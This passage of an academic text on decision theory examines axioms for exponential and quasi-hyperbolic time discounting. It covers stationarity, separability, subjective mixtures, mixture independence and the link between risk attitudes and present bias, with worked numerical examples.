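| Initial trade-off independence | (a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) if and only if (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y) | Trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on what follows |
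| Stationarity | (a, x) ≽ (a, y) if and only if x ≽ y | Dropping a common first outcome and moving the rest forward leaves the preference unchanged |

They also assume that preferences are a weak order, that the first period matters, and that preferences are continuous over streams that are constant from some period on. Constant equivalence and tail robustness cover all other streams. Preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if the person discounts exponentially, with a continuous, nonconstant u.

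The proof first derives joint independence, which makes every group of periods separable from the others.

- Periods 1 and 2 are separable from the rest by assumption. Under stationarity, putting a common outcome in front changes nothing, so periods 2 and 3 are separable too, and so are periods 3 and 4, and so on.
- Stationarity holds for every common first outcome, so that outcome cannot affect the ranking of what follows. Periods 2 onward are therefore separable from period 1, and repeating the argument covers all periods from any later date onward.
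- These groups overlap. By Gorman's theorem, if two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, their common part and the parts outside it are also separable. Applying this repeatedly covers every group.

Streams that are constant after period T therefore have an additive value, V_1(x_1) + … + V_T(x_T) + R_T(c), where R_T(c) is the value of the constant tail. As with streams of lotteries, stationarity then makes each V_t equal to δ times V_{t−1} plus a constant. Writing u for V_1 gives a single utility function without requiring a monotonicity axiom.

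We can derive the tail's value in the same way. Let R(c) be the value of a constant stream of c. The stream consists of c now followed by the same stream one period later, so R(c) = u(c) + δR(c). δ cannot be 1, because then u(c) would be zero for every c and period 1 would not matter. Tail robustness rules out δ above 1, so R(c) = u(c)/(1 − δ), the usual discounted sum.

Stationarity alone would not be enough. One person in the discussion of Epstein's theory valued a stream by U(c, y) = c + (0.9 − 0.1c)U(y), where consumption c lies between 0 and 1. This person satisfies stationarity for sure streams, but prefers consuming 0.5 and then 0.59 to consuming 1 and then 0 if nothing follows (1.0015 against 1), and has the opposite preference if consumption of 1 follows forever (4.576 against 4.6). Initial trade-off independence rules out this reversal. It allows quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which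 violates only stationarity.

### Seven axioms and two utility functions

Montiel Olea and Strzalecki build on this system but require stationarity only from period 2 onward. Separability for the first two periods then no longer implies separability for the others, so they have to assume more separability.

| Condition | Bleichrodt and colleagues | Montiel Olea and Strzalecki |
|---|---|---|
| Periods assumed to matter | Period 1 | Periods 1 and 2 |
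| Trade-offs between periods 1 and 2 do not depend on later outcomes | Assumed | Assumed |
| Trade-offs between periods 2 and 3 do not depend on later outcomes | Follows | Assumed |
| The outcome in period 1 does not affect the ranking of what follows | Follows | Assumed |
| Stationarity | From period 1 | From period 2 |

The three separability conditions make up a single axiom. With weak order, continuity, constant equivalence and a version of tail robustness, there are seven conditions in total.

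The condition on period 1 excludes someone whose patience depends on the outcome in period 1. They might discount the future with δ = 0.95 after a good outcome and δ = 0.8 after a bad one. For any given outcome in period 1, they satisfy stationarity from period 2.

Preferences satisfy the seven axioms if and only if the person ranks streams by

U(x) = u(x_1) + δv(x_2) + δ²v(x_3) + …,

where u and v are continuous, neither is constant, and δ lies between 0 and 1. Koopmans' argument applies from period 2 onward and gives all those periods the same function v. But no axiom connects v with u. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting requires v to be β times u, apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking.

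Present-biased choices do not establish the missing link, as the earlier example of cake today and salad on every later day showed. The same can happen with money. If δ = 0.9, v(x) = √x and u(x) = √x + x/10, a person takes $100 now over $150 next period, because the $100 is worth 20 and the $150 is worth about 11. If both payments are delayed by one period, the person waits for the $150, which is worth about 11 in period 2 terms, compared with 10 for the $100.

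This person satisfies early bias even when it is applied to every possible trade-off. The difference between u and v is x/10, which rises with x, so any increase in money is worth more in period 1 than in a later period. Moving a balanced trade-off to the present therefore always favours the earlier benefit, as early bias requires. But the ratio of v to u is 0.67 at $25 and 0.5 at $100, so no single β fits. An experimenter who assumed square-root utility in every period would conclude that the person was more present-biased for larger sums.

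Montiel Olea and Strzalecki offer three ways to force v to be a multiple of u. Each makes the person's trade-offs in period 1 agree with their later ones.

### Annuity compensation

A longer delay later on can match the larger first drop in quasi-hyperbolic weights. Suppose δ = 0.9 and β = 0.729, which is 0.9³. Delaying a payment from now to next period multiplies its value by βδ = 0.729 × 0.9 = 0.6561, and so does delaying it from period 2 to period 6. Someone who would give up $20 now to get $30 next period would then also give up $20 in period 2 to get $30 in period 6, if they started with the same payments.

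Most values of β are not exact powers of δ, so the annuity compensation axiom allows the later payoff to occur in several periods. These periods form a set M, called the annuity. The axiom requires that some M satisfy the following condition for all outcomes a, b, c, d and e. The person prefers "a in period 1, b in period 2" to "c in period 1, d in period 2" if and only if they prefer "a in period 2, b in every period of M" to "c in period 2, d in every period of M". Outcome e fills all other periods.

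The first comparison depends on u(a) + δv(b), and the second on v(a) + κv(b), where κ is the weight of the annuity relative to period 2. Since both sums rank all pairs (a, b) in the same way, the uniqueness of additive representations makes v a multiple of u. The multiple is

β = the sum of δ^(t−3) over all periods t in M.

One can find the annuity by going through the powers of δ from largest to smallest and keeping each one that does not push the total above β. For β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the first payoffs are in periods 7, 33 and 65. They contribute 0.6561, 0.0424 and 0.0015, which add up to 0.69995, and later payoffs supply the rest.

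This procedure reaches every β up to 1 only if δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.4, a payoff in period 3 contributes 1, but payoffs in all later periods together contribute only 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so no annuity gives β = 0.8. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki therefore add an axiom that keeps δ at or above 0.5. It requires the person to like having the better of two outcomes in every period from period 3 on at least as much as having it in period 2 alone. They consider the axiom innocuous because most estimates put δ close to 1 for any reasonable period length.

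Their theorem needs a small correction. It states that these nine axioms imply a β of at most 1, but annuity compensation also allows larger values. With δ = 0.9 and β = 1.9, for example, an annuity in periods 3 and 4 compensates exactly, because 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A person with these parameters has a strong future bias but satisfies all nine axioms. Adding early bias to the axioms removes the problem.

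Because the axiom varies dates, experimenters can use it to estimate β without knowing the curvature of u. The axiom itself is less convenient to test. It requires only that some annuity works, so the failure of a particular annuity does not refute it.

### Trade-off consistency

The remaining two methods use streams (a, b), which give outcome a in period 1 and then outcome b forever. Without early bias, both methods allow any positive β.

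Trade-off consistency requires improvements to have the same order of importance in period 1 as in later periods. The person with the extra x/10 in period 1 violates it. If their payment in every later period fell from $36 to about $23, they would lose 10.8 units of discounted utility. They would accept this loss to receive $100 now instead of $25, a gain of 12.5, but not to receive $36 now instead of nothing, a gain of only 9.6. So in period 1, the step from $25 to $100 matters more than the step from nothing to $36.

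If the same improvements apply to every later period instead, the order changes. The step from $25 to $100 is now worth 45 units and the step from nothing to $36 is worth 54, so the person would give up more in period 1 for the second improvement. The axiom forbids this pattern:

- If (b, e_2) ≽ (a, e_1) and (c, e_1) ≽ (d, e_2), then replacing a with b in period 1 is worth at least as much as replacing c with d. The change from e_1 to e_2 in later periods serves as a common measure.
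- If also (e_3, a) ~ (e_4, b), then (e_3, c) ≽ (e_4, d). A loss in period 1 that exactly offsets replacing a with b in later periods must be at least enough to offset replacing c with d there.

The second half of the axiom exchanges the roles of period 1 and the later periods. Together, the two halves imply that u and v rank utility differences in the same order. Since outcomes have no gaps, v must therefore be a positive multiple of u plus a constant.

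### Subjective mixtures

The third method uses the person's own judgements to define something like mixing. For any outcomes a and b, let the subjective mixture m(a, b) be an outcome that, received in every period, is exactly as good as receiving a in period 1 and b in every later period.

Suppose u(x) = √x, δ = 0.9 and β = 0.7. The weight of period 1 is 1, and the weights of all later periods add up to 0.7 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 6.3. For $100 in period 1 and $25 in every later period, the constant payment must therefore satisfy

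7.3 × √m = 10 + 6.3 × 5 = 41.5.

This gives √m of about 5.68, so m($100, $25) is about $32.32. The order matters, since m($25, $100) is about $86.77. The utility of the subjective mixture is a weighted average of the utilities of a and b, with weights of 1/7.3 (about 0.14) on a and 6.3/7.3 (about 0.86) on b. This equals the expected value of u for a lottery that gives a and b with those probabilities, although the person has only compared sure payments.

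The mixture of two streams consists of the subjective mixture of their first outcomes followed by the subjective mixture of their later outcomes. Under the independence axiom, if (a, b) ≽ (a′, b′), then mixing both streams with the same third stream preserves the preference, whether the third stream comes first or second in the mixture. Under a monotonicity axiom, a better outcome in period 1 or in the later periods makes a stream better.

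If v is a multiple of u, the axiom holds because the value of a mixed stream is a weighted average of the values of the streams being mixed. With the parameters above, "$100, then $25 forever" is worth 41.5 and "nothing, then $100 forever" is worth 63. Their mixture pays about $1.88 in period 1 and $86.77 in each later period. It is worth about 60.05, which is also the average of 41.5 and 63 under the same weights.

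The person with the extra x/10 in period 1 fails this test too. They are indifferent between "$100, then $25 forever" and "nothing, then about $52.16 forever", both worth 65. Mixing each with nothing gives "$3.85, then $0.55 forever" and "nothing, then $1.51 forever". These are worth about 9.0 and 11.1, so the person is no longer indifferent.

Montiel Olea and Strzalecki also give a variant that follows work by Yutaka Nakamura. It compares mixtures of mixtures and requires that (m(a, b), m(c, d)) be as good as (m(a, c), m(b, d)) when the outcomes are in a certain order. Swapping b and c does not change a weighted average of weighted averages, because both have the weight 0.14 × 0.86.

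Economists who study uncertainty use the same device. In *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues define subjective mixtures of acts and show that they obey the same algebra as the mixtures in Anscombe and Aumann's model, so mixture axioms can be stated without given probabilities. In *A General Theory of Subjective Mixtures*, Ghirardato and Pennesi (2020) extend the construction to a wider class of preferences.

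### Can subjective mixtures replace the separability axioms?

Although independence for subjective mixtures resembles mixture independence, Montiel Olea and Strzalecki still need their separability conditions. Their independence axiom covers only streams that are constant from period 2 on, so it does not restrict how later periods affect one another. Suppose someone values a stream by adding the square root of the first payment to 6.3 times the square root of the lowest later payment. When the later payments are all equal, this person behaves just like the quasi-hyperbolic discounter above, so they satisfy the independence axiom. But no discounted sum represents their ranking of other streams.

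Anchugina asks whether an n-period version of the axiom would make the separability conditions unnecessary, as ordinary mixture independence does. No answer seems to have been published. By December 2025, the IDEAS database listed more than fifty works that cite Montiel Olea and Strzalecki. None of their titles mentions an answer, though a work could contain one without mentioning it in the title.

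The short proof that mixture independence implies joint independence does not carry over directly. It uses half-and-half mixtures, in which the order of the ingredients does not matter, whereas m($100, $25) and m($25, $100) differ. But a different proof shows that the implication still holds if outcomes are sums of money, preferences are continuous, and more money in any period is strictly better.

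Now let m(a, b) be the payment that, received in all n periods, is as good as receiving a in period 1 and b in the others. Mixing two streams means applying m to their payments in each period. The derivation assumes that mixing each of two streams with the same third stream, in either order, preserves the preference between them.

- The stream (a, b, …, b) is as good as a constant m(a, b), and (c, d, …, d) is as good as a constant m(c, d). By the axiom, mixing the first pair of equally good streams with the second gives equally good results. Hence m(m(a, c), m(b, d)) = m(m(a, b), m(c, d)).
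- Mixing a with itself gives a, and m is continuous and increases with both payments. A theorem by János Aczél shows that any such operation satisfying the equation is a weighted average on some scale u. For a fixed λ between 0 and 1, u(m(a, b)) = λu(a) + (1 − λ)u(b).
- On this scale, subjective mixing is ordinary mixing in the proportion λ. Repeated mixing produces proportions as close as one likes to any other, and continuity covers the rest. Mixture independence therefore holds for lists of utilities.
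- The theorem for streams of lotteries now applies to these lists and gives the sum of w(t)u(x_t).

The argument also applies to infinite streams that are constant from some period on, if we treat the constant tail as one more period. Adding stationarity from period 2, early bias and the usual conditions on remote tails gives quasi-hyperbolic weights.

The stronger axiom excludes preferences like those of the person who looks at the lowest later payment. With three periods, this person is indifferent between $100 in period 2 alone and nothing at all, because the lowest later payment is zero in both. Mixing each with $100 in period 3 alone gives the first stream about $1.88 in period 2 and $74.48 in period 3, while the second still pays nothing in period 2, so the person now prefers the first.

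Replacing the separability axioms makes the theory shorter but harder to judge. A person can consider directly whether next year's income should affect a choice between this month and next month, but to judge the mixture axiom, they must first work out a constant equivalent for every period of both streams, then compare the streams these amounts form.

### Discounting from concern for future well-being

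Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, also start from sure streams but explain β differently. They distinguish the utility of an outcome when it occurs from well-being, which is a person's overall utility at a given date, including their concern for the future. Someone who is going to Hawaii in two weeks benefits next week from looking forward to the trip. On this view, a person who cares about their future should care about their well-being at every later date.

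Let U_t be well-being in period t. For an exponential discounter, U_1 = u(x_1) + δU_2, so well-being in period 3 matters today only through its effect on well-being in period 2. Galperti and Strulovici let all later well-being count directly:

U_1 = u(x_1) + γ(αU_2 + α²U_3 + α³U_4 + …),

where γ is positive and α lies between 0 and 1. The same formula applies from period 2 onward, so γ(αU_3 + α²U_4 + …) equals U_2 − u(x_2). Substituting this gives

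U_1 = u(x_1) − αu(x_2) + (1 + γ)αU_2.

Repeating the substitution for U_2, U_3 and so on produces quasi-hyperbolic weights, with δ = (1 + γ)α and β = γ/(1 + γ). Since γ is positive and finite, β is below 1, so present bias follows without a separate axiom.

For β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, γ is about 2.33 and α is 0.285. The weights on well-being in periods 2, 3 and 4 are about 0.665, 0.190 and 0.054, so they decline much faster than the weights on outcomes. An outcome in period 3 raises well-being in period 3 and in period 2. Its total weight is therefore 0.190 + 0.665², or about 0.632, the same as βδ².

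The main axioms restrict the ranking of streams as follows:

- Suppose two streams have the same first outcome, and for every later date the person finds their continuations from that date equally good. Then the streams are equally good.
- Immediate consumption and well-being at different later dates contribute separately to present well-being.
- Suppose two streams have the same first outcome and equally good continuations from period 2. Then deleting period 2 from both and moving the rest forward leaves the preference unchanged.

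With some technical conditions, these axioms give a sum in which a function G transforms each future level of well-being. A final axiom makes G linear by requiring that trade-offs between consumption in different periods not depend on consumption in other periods, so this derivation still requires separability. Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, apply the theory to generations and show that quasi-hyperbolic preferences are the only ones in their class whose trade-offs are independent in this way. Exponential discounting is a limiting case, in which direct concern for generations after the next one becomes negligible.

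The generational version explains present bias intuitively. A grandmother cares about her granddaughter both directly and through her son's well-being. She therefore wants her son to leave more to his daughter than he would choose to. In his position, she would also keep more for herself than she wants him to keep.

Galperti and Strulovici argue that this is a better foundation than stationarity from period 2. If consumption counts in the same way in every period, they see no good reason for stationarity to fail only at the first step. In their theory, the present differs because it enters as immediate consumption, while every later period enters as well-being.

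That is a reason to find the formula plausible, but choices between streams cannot confirm it. Any quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β below 1 satisfies both sets of axioms, so the same choices could come from a person who cares about future well-being or from one who simply gives extra weight to the present.

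## Judging how much mixture independence assumes

These theorems depend mainly on mixture independence, which is easier to defend for states of the world than for periods. Suppose a bettor on a horse race mixes two acts half and half. Only one horse wins, and the bettor receives the prize that one act or the other assigns to that horse. The bettor never receives the prizes for the other horses, so they cannot make this prize more or less valuable.

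Periods do not exclude one another in this way, so Anchugina doubts whether the axiom is compelling for time. If each period's outcome is drawn separately, someone who mixes two streams half and half usually receives some outcomes from one and some from the other. The chance that every outcome comes from the same stream is 1 in 2 with two periods and 1 in 512 with ten.

For example, suppose a person prefers ten weeks of French lessons to ten weeks of swimming. If each is mixed half and half with ten weeks of Spanish lessons, the first mixture gives French in some weeks and Spanish in others, so the person learns neither language. The second gives Spanish in some weeks and swimming in others, and the person at least enjoys the swimming. Preferring the second mixture seems sensible, but it violates mixture independence.

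### One function for risk and for time

Mixture independence rules out more than complementary periods. Suppose people rank streams by

D(1)φ(v(x_1)) + D(2)φ(v(x_2)) + … + D(n)φ(v(x_n)),

where v(x_t) is the expected utility of the lottery in period t and φ is a continuous, increasing function. They all satisfy joint independence, because outcomes that two streams share add the same amount to both sums. But if at least two periods matter, they satisfy mixture independence only if φ is a straight line.

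To see why, let p and q be the values of v in two periods s and t that matter. For small changes, a unit of v in period s is worth D(s)φ′(p)/D(t)φ′(q) units in period t. Under mixture independence, equally good streams lie on parallel straight lines, so this rate must be the same for all p and q. The slope φ′ must therefore be constant. (The uniqueness of additive representations gives the same result if φ has no derivative.)

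Now let φ be the logarithm and give two periods equal weight. Adding the logarithms ranks streams in the same order as multiplying the two values of v. The table compares x and y before and after each is mixed 50-50 with z, whose values are 1 and 0.05.

| Stream | v in period 1 | v in period 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| x mixed with z | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
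| y mixed with z | 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.1575 |

The person prefers x to y, but prefers y's mixture to x's. Mixing lowers both streams in the second period, but only y gains in the first period to make up for it.

Anchugina leaves open whether joint independence, together with other plausible conditions, implies mixture independence. This example shows that the conditions below do not imply it, even together. If all values of v lie between 0.01 and 1, the logarithmic ranking satisfies weak order, non-triviality, mixture continuity, monotonicity and joint independence. It also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition for lotteries within a single period. With weights of δ^(t−1), it is stationary and impatient too. Any further condition that would yield mixture independence has to connect attitudes to risk with attitudes to unevenness over time.

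Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, discuss a ranking of this kind that Selden and Stux proposed. The person first uses one utility function, for risk, to replace each period's lottery with an equally good sure amount. They then use a second function, for substitution over time, to add up the discounted utilities of these amounts. Under mixture independence, the two functions can differ only in scale and origin.

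Suppose the function for risk is √x and the function for substitution is x, with two equally weighted periods. This person values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25 but doesn't mind uneven income, so $100 in period 1 alone is as good as $50 in each period. Mixing each of these streams half and half with $100 in period 2 alone breaks the indifference. The first mixture gives an even chance of $100 or nothing in each period, worth $25 + $25 = $50. The second gives an even chance of $50 or nothing in period 1 and an even chance of $50 or $100 in period 2, worth about $12.50 + $72.86 = $85.36.

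Economists often use the utility function c^(1−α)/(1−α), where c is consumption. With additive expected utility, α measures relative risk aversion, and 1/α measures how readily the person shifts consumption between periods. Chew and Epstein note that such models have fitted data on consumption and asset returns poorly, and that several economists suspect this is because a single parameter determines both.

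### Habits and smooth streams

Some habits violate even joint independence. Suppose a person enjoys spending only to the extent that it exceeds half of the previous period's spending, and ranks three-period streams by

√x_1 + √(x_2 − ½x_1) + √(x_3 − ½x_2).

For periods 2 and 3, the person can have either $36 and then $67, or $64 and then $48. If spending in period 1 was zero, these options add 13 and 12, so the person chooses the first. If that spending was $64, they add 9 and about 9.7, so the person chooses the second, which avoids a sharp drop in spending in period 2.

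Some habits don't cause this problem. If the utility of each period is u(x_t) minus half of the previous period's u, the total is ½u(x_1) + ½u(x_2) + u(x_3). This is still a weighted sum, so the person satisfies mixture independence. To an observer, they seem to care twice as much about the last period as about either of the others.

A preference for smooth streams is harder to accommodate. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, mixture independence makes (½, ½) exactly as good as either. But Wakai (2008) notes in *A Model of Utility Smoothing* that experiments have found that people prefer to spread good and bad outcomes evenly over time. In Wakai's model, a person compares current utility with average future utility and discounts gains more than losses.

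In a two-period example, suppose a person gives the future a weight of 0.4 if it is better than the present and 0.5 if it is worse, and gives the present the remaining weight. The person is then indifferent between the streams (1, 0) and (½, ½), which are both worth 0.5. Mixing each half and half with (0, 1) gives (½, ½), which is still worth 0.5, and (¼, ¾), which is worth 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.45. The person is no longer indifferent because mixing smooths the first stream and makes the second uneven.

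Such preferences need not make people change their plans, since Wakai's model is dynamically consistent. *Intertemporal utility smoothing under uncertainty* (Wakai, 2013) extends the model and separates the taste for smoothness from ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities.

### Correlation between periods

Streams of lotteries cannot show whether a person cares about correlation directly. But if an expected-utility maximiser does care, the ranking of independent draws is affected too. Take the person who maximises the expected square root of total utility, which makes them dislike it when good periods coincide. If the chances of a good outcome in two periods are p and q, independent draws are worth

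p + q − 0.59pq.

The streams (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both worth 1, so the person is indifferent between them. Mixing each stream equally with (1, 0) gives (1, 0), still worth 1, and (½, ½), worth about 0.85. The person now prefers the first mixture, so mixture independence fails.

This ranking also has the form with φ, because adding −log(1 − 0.59p) and −log(1 − 0.59q) orders the streams the same way. Here φ gets steeper as p rises. The patient who needs two doses of a medicine is the opposite case and wants the good draws to coincide. This patient ranks positive chances by pq, so φ is the logarithm, which gets flatter. In symmetrical cases like these, with two periods and two outcomes, the curvature of φ therefore shows an expected-utility maximiser's attitude to correlation, and a linear φ means indifference to it.

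Andersen and Harrison reject the additive utility function as a description of their experimental subjects' preferences because the subjects were averse to correlation in their income over time. On average, Rohde and Yu's subjects disliked positive correlation and liked negative correlation, but many individuals were insensitive to correlation.

Most subjects' attitudes to positive and negative correlation differed in a way that violates expected utility over whole streams. A model that drops additivity but keeps expected utility, such as Epstein's model with consumption-dependent discounting, would therefore not fit these subjects either.

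The average effect was small. Stanca takes a figure from a version of this experiment that encouraged subjects to think about correlation. For a gamble paying 10 or 5 in each of two periods, the sure equivalent was about 0.8% lower when one draw determined both payments than when each payment was drawn separately.

To match this figure, Stanca uses a model that separates risk aversion from substitution, with relative risk aversion of about 1.2 and an elasticity of substitution of 1.5. In the additive model, the same elasticity would imply risk aversion of only 0.67. Additive utility may still be a good approximation for small payments a few weeks apart, but these experiments provide little evidence about risks that affect a person's income for decades.

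### Random delivery dates

Discounted expected utility also predicts that people like uncertainty about when a prize will arrive. With δ = 0.9, a prize that arrives after either one or three periods, with equal chances, has an expected weight of ½(0.9 + 0.729) = 0.8145. A prize that is certain to arrive after two periods has a weight of 0.81. The discount function is convex, so it falls by less each period, and moving the prize one period earlier raises its weight by more than moving it one period later lowers it.

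Present bias makes this prediction much stronger. Suppose the prize is again equally likely to arrive on either of two dates, now or in two periods. With δ = 0.9, an exponential discounter values this random date at 0.905 and certain delivery next period at 0.9. Adding present bias with β = 0.7 changes these values to about 0.78 and 0.63, so the random date is worth about 24% more than the certain one.

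Strictly speaking, this choice has to be modeled as a lottery over whole streams, because independent draws in different periods could deliver the prize twice or not at all. But under correlation indifference, the weights derived from streams of lotteries also determine the value of receiving the prize on a random date.

The evidence on whether people prefer a random or a certain date is mixed. Pan (2022), in *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries*, summarises three studies. In a survey of business owners and managers, a majority chose the random date. In another survey, 146 managers tended to prefer the certain date, especially when the random date had a small chance of being very early. In a laboratory experiment with 196 subjects, most chose the certain date in most questions.

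Applying an increasing function φ to each discounted value before taking the expected value can change the prediction. With φ(s) = −1/s, the random date in the first example is worth −1.241 and the certain date −1.235, so the person prefers the certain date.

But with this φ, a person can prefer that the larger of two possible prizes come later. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the person receives a prize of utility 2 or one of utility 1, and one prize would arrive after one period and the other after three. The person values the gamble at −0.90 if the larger prize comes late, but at only −0.96 if it comes early. Most people would presumably want the larger prize to come early, a preference known as stochastic impatience.

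Pan shows that the conflict between stochastic impatience and a dislike of random dates is quite general. Under weak assumptions about risk, a person with stochastic impatience and no future bias must like random dates, at least when the possible dates are close together. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β at most 1 has no future bias, so applying φ to the discounted value cannot produce both properties. Pan reconciles them by allowing future bias, for example with weights of 0.9, 0.9⁴ and 0.9⁹ after one, two and three periods, which fall by a larger proportion at each step.

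Stationarity itself is compatible with disliking random dates. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, study preferences over single prizes with random delivery times and assume that adding the same independent delay to two options doesn't change which is better. Together with monotonicity and continuity, this implies that the person replaces a random time T with an equally good certain time Φ(T), then discounts exponentially. The certain time is an average of terms of the form

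(1/a) log E[e^(aT)],

where E is the expected value and a can take different values. Expected discounted utility uses only a = ln δ. With δ = 0.9, it treats a wait of one or three periods as a certain wait of about 1.95. With a = −ln δ, the same gamble is equivalent to a wait of about 2.05, so the person prefers to wait two periods for certain. For single prizes, exponential discounting therefore doesn't commit anyone to liking random dates. It does so only in combination with expected discounted utility.

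### Restricting what one may mix

Theorists of uncertainty weakened independence mainly because people often prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. Their axioms require independence only for some mixtures. If periods replace states, the same axioms allow a person to like or dislike variation over time. The table assumes weak order, continuity and monotonicity throughout.

| Mixtures that must preserve preferences | Further assumption | Resulting value of a stream |
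|---|---|---|
| With any third stream | None | A weighted sum with fixed weights |
| With a third stream, if all three streams have their better and worse periods in the same order | None | A weighted sum in which a period's weight depends on its place in that order |
| With constant streams only | A taste for smoothing | The lowest weighted average over a set of possible weights |
| With one constant stream if with another, in the same proportion | A taste for smoothing | The lowest total of a weighted average and a penalty on the weights used |

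As Anchugina notes, Wakai uses the version for constant streams. The two-period example above, where the future has a weight of 0.4 or 0.5, satisfies this version because adding a constant stream cannot smooth one option more than another. It also satisfies the version based on the order of periods, but the two versions can differ when there are more than two periods.

Weights that depend on order are called Choquet weights. *Time discounting under uncertainty* credits Itzhak Gilboa with using them to describe aversion to variation in payments over time, and applies them to uncertain events instead. In its example, a firm is indifferent between solar, which pays 10 if the Democrats win an election, and coal, which pays 10 if the Republicans win. The government then delays both payments by a year and, in the meantime, provides a tax cut worth 7 if the Republicans win.

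The tax cut comes with either investment, so a strong form of stationarity requires the firm to remain indifferent. But solar now pays something whoever wins, while coal pays 17 or nothing. Suppose the firm ignores discounting and gives the better result a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. Each investment was worth 4 before the tax cut was added, but solar is now worth 8.2 and coal 6.8.

A weaker form of stationarity allows inserting an uncertain payment only if it rises and falls with the payments that follow, so that it cannot hedge them. The firm still discounts each possible stream exponentially, but then takes a Choquet-weighted average over events, so it can dislike correlation between periods.

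*Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) considers a planner who is unsure of the right discount factor. It motivates this with a survey in which economists recommended an average discount rate of 3.96% for long-term projects, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. The planner evaluates a stream of utilities x by the lowest value of

(1−δ)(x_1 + δx_2 + δ²x_3 + …) + c(δ)

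over all discount factors δ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The penalty c(δ) is low for factors the planner trusts and infinite for those the planner rules out.

Suppose the planner fully trusts the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 and excludes all others. A stream with utility 1 only in period 1 is worth 0.5 with the first factor and 0.1 with the second, so the planner values it at 0.1. A stream with utility 1 in every period except the first is worth 0.5 or 0.9, so the planner values it at 0.5. An equal mixture of the two streams gives utility ½ in every period and is worth 0.5 with either factor. Under mixture linearity, it would be worth 0.3, the average of the two streams' values. If the planner trusted 0.5 less and gave it a penalty of 0.2, the value of the second stream would rise to 0.7.

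Under the main new axiom, if adding a project to an existing stream makes the stream at least as good as before, so does adding the same project one period later. This axiom restricts the weights to exponential ones. Single-factor exponential discounting follows if the planner also ignores changes of scale, always values a gain in any one period, and remains indifferent between two streams when any common stream is added to both. The last condition is close to mixture independence, and the planner in the example violates it. A planner who considers several factors can also be dynamically inconsistent, whereas Wakai's smoother is not.

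In Wang (2026), *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, a period's weight depends on the rewards in every period. The weight is proportional to

d_t e^(u(x_t)/λ),

where d_t is a discount factor the person starts with and λ reflects the cost of shifting attention. All the weights add up to 1, so a larger reward attracts attention at the expense of the others. The model assumes independence only for probability mixtures with a single immediate reward. Two further axioms govern how the value of a sequence changes when it gains another reward or when the person groups some of its rewards together.

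For two periods with equal starting factors and λ = 1, utilities of 2 and 0 have a total value of about 1.76. Raising the second utility to 0.2 lowers the total to about 1.74, because the small reward draws attention away from the large one. This violates both monotonicity and mixture independence. Wang cites experiments with a similar pattern, in which adding £3 in 52 weeks to "£75 today" made the offer less attractive to people.

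If the starting factors are all equal and the only reward arrives after T periods, its weight is 1/(1 + Te^(−v)), where v is its utility divided by λ. For a given reward, this weight falls hyperbolically with T, even though the person started with no preference for early rewards. The model can also produce aversion to correlation if λ is high, and aversion to random dates if the prize is large enough.

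One could also weaken independence for probability mixtures of whole lotteries. *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences* (Sarver, 2018) develops a non-expected-utility model whose main axiom is a dislike of such mixtures.

### When attitudes to risk produce present bias

Within a single period, mixture independence rules out the choices Allais described, in which people attach special value to certainty. This matters for quasi-hyperbolic discounting because the same attitude can produce present bias.

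Suppose any promised reward has a 5% chance of falling through with each period of delay. Suppose also that the person has no other reason to discount and treats every chance p below 1 as if it were 0.7p. A reward now, in period 1, is certain and has a weight of 1. Rewards in periods 2, 3 and 4 have weights of 0.7 × 0.95, 0.7 × 0.95² and 0.7 × 0.95³. These are the quasi-hyperbolic weights for β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, but here β measures an attitude to risk.

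*A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences* (Saito, 2015) shows that the connection does not depend on a particular formula. A person chooses between two dated rewards, and the probability of receiving a reward falls steadily towards zero as its date gets later. At each later date, if the rewards are still promised, the person updates the probabilities and applies the same attitude to risk. In continuous time, each attitude in the table is equivalent to the pattern beside it.

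| Attitude to risk | Pattern of choices as the rewards approach |
|---|---|
| Independence: reducing both chances in the same proportion never changes the preference | The preference never changes |
| Certainty effect: if a certain smaller prize and a risky larger one are equally good, reducing both chances favours the larger prize | If the two rewards are equally good when the smaller is immediate, the person preferred the larger at every earlier date |
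| Common ratio effect: the same shift occurs even if neither prize was certain at first | If they are equally good at some date, the person preferred the larger before it and prefers the smaller after it |

Saito calls the last two patterns quasi-hyperbolic and hyperbolic discounting. With discrete periods, the attitude to risk still implies the pattern over time, but the converse can fail. Whole periods produce only some probabilities, so we can't learn about the others from choices over time. Saito earlier claimed that the two were equivalent in discrete time, and corrects that claim here.

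The result for independence rules out a popular explanation of dynamic inconsistency. Biologists and psychologists have suggested that people discount hyperbolically because the risk of losing a reward changes with time or is unknown. An expected-utility maximiser who updates the probabilities never reverses a choice for this reason. The explanation can work if the payment date is itself uncertain, but Saito's assumptions don't cover that case.

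If present bias comes from the certainty effect, mixture independence is the wrong foundation for β. Anchugina's formula could still describe choices between promised payments, but not the much weaker present bias that Keren and Roelofsma found when both payments were uncertain. Saito leaves open whether risk attitudes cause hyperbolic discounting or whether something else, such as temptation, causes both.

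### Consistency and dominance

Anchugina concedes that mixture independence appears to be a strong assumption, but argues that it replaces the separability conditions other theorists need. This is a fair defence against Epstein and Hayashi, whose discounted sums also use one function for both risk and substitution, so mixture independence is no more restrictive in that respect. The defence is weaker against Koopmans, whose theory concerns sure streams and does not restrict attitudes to risk.

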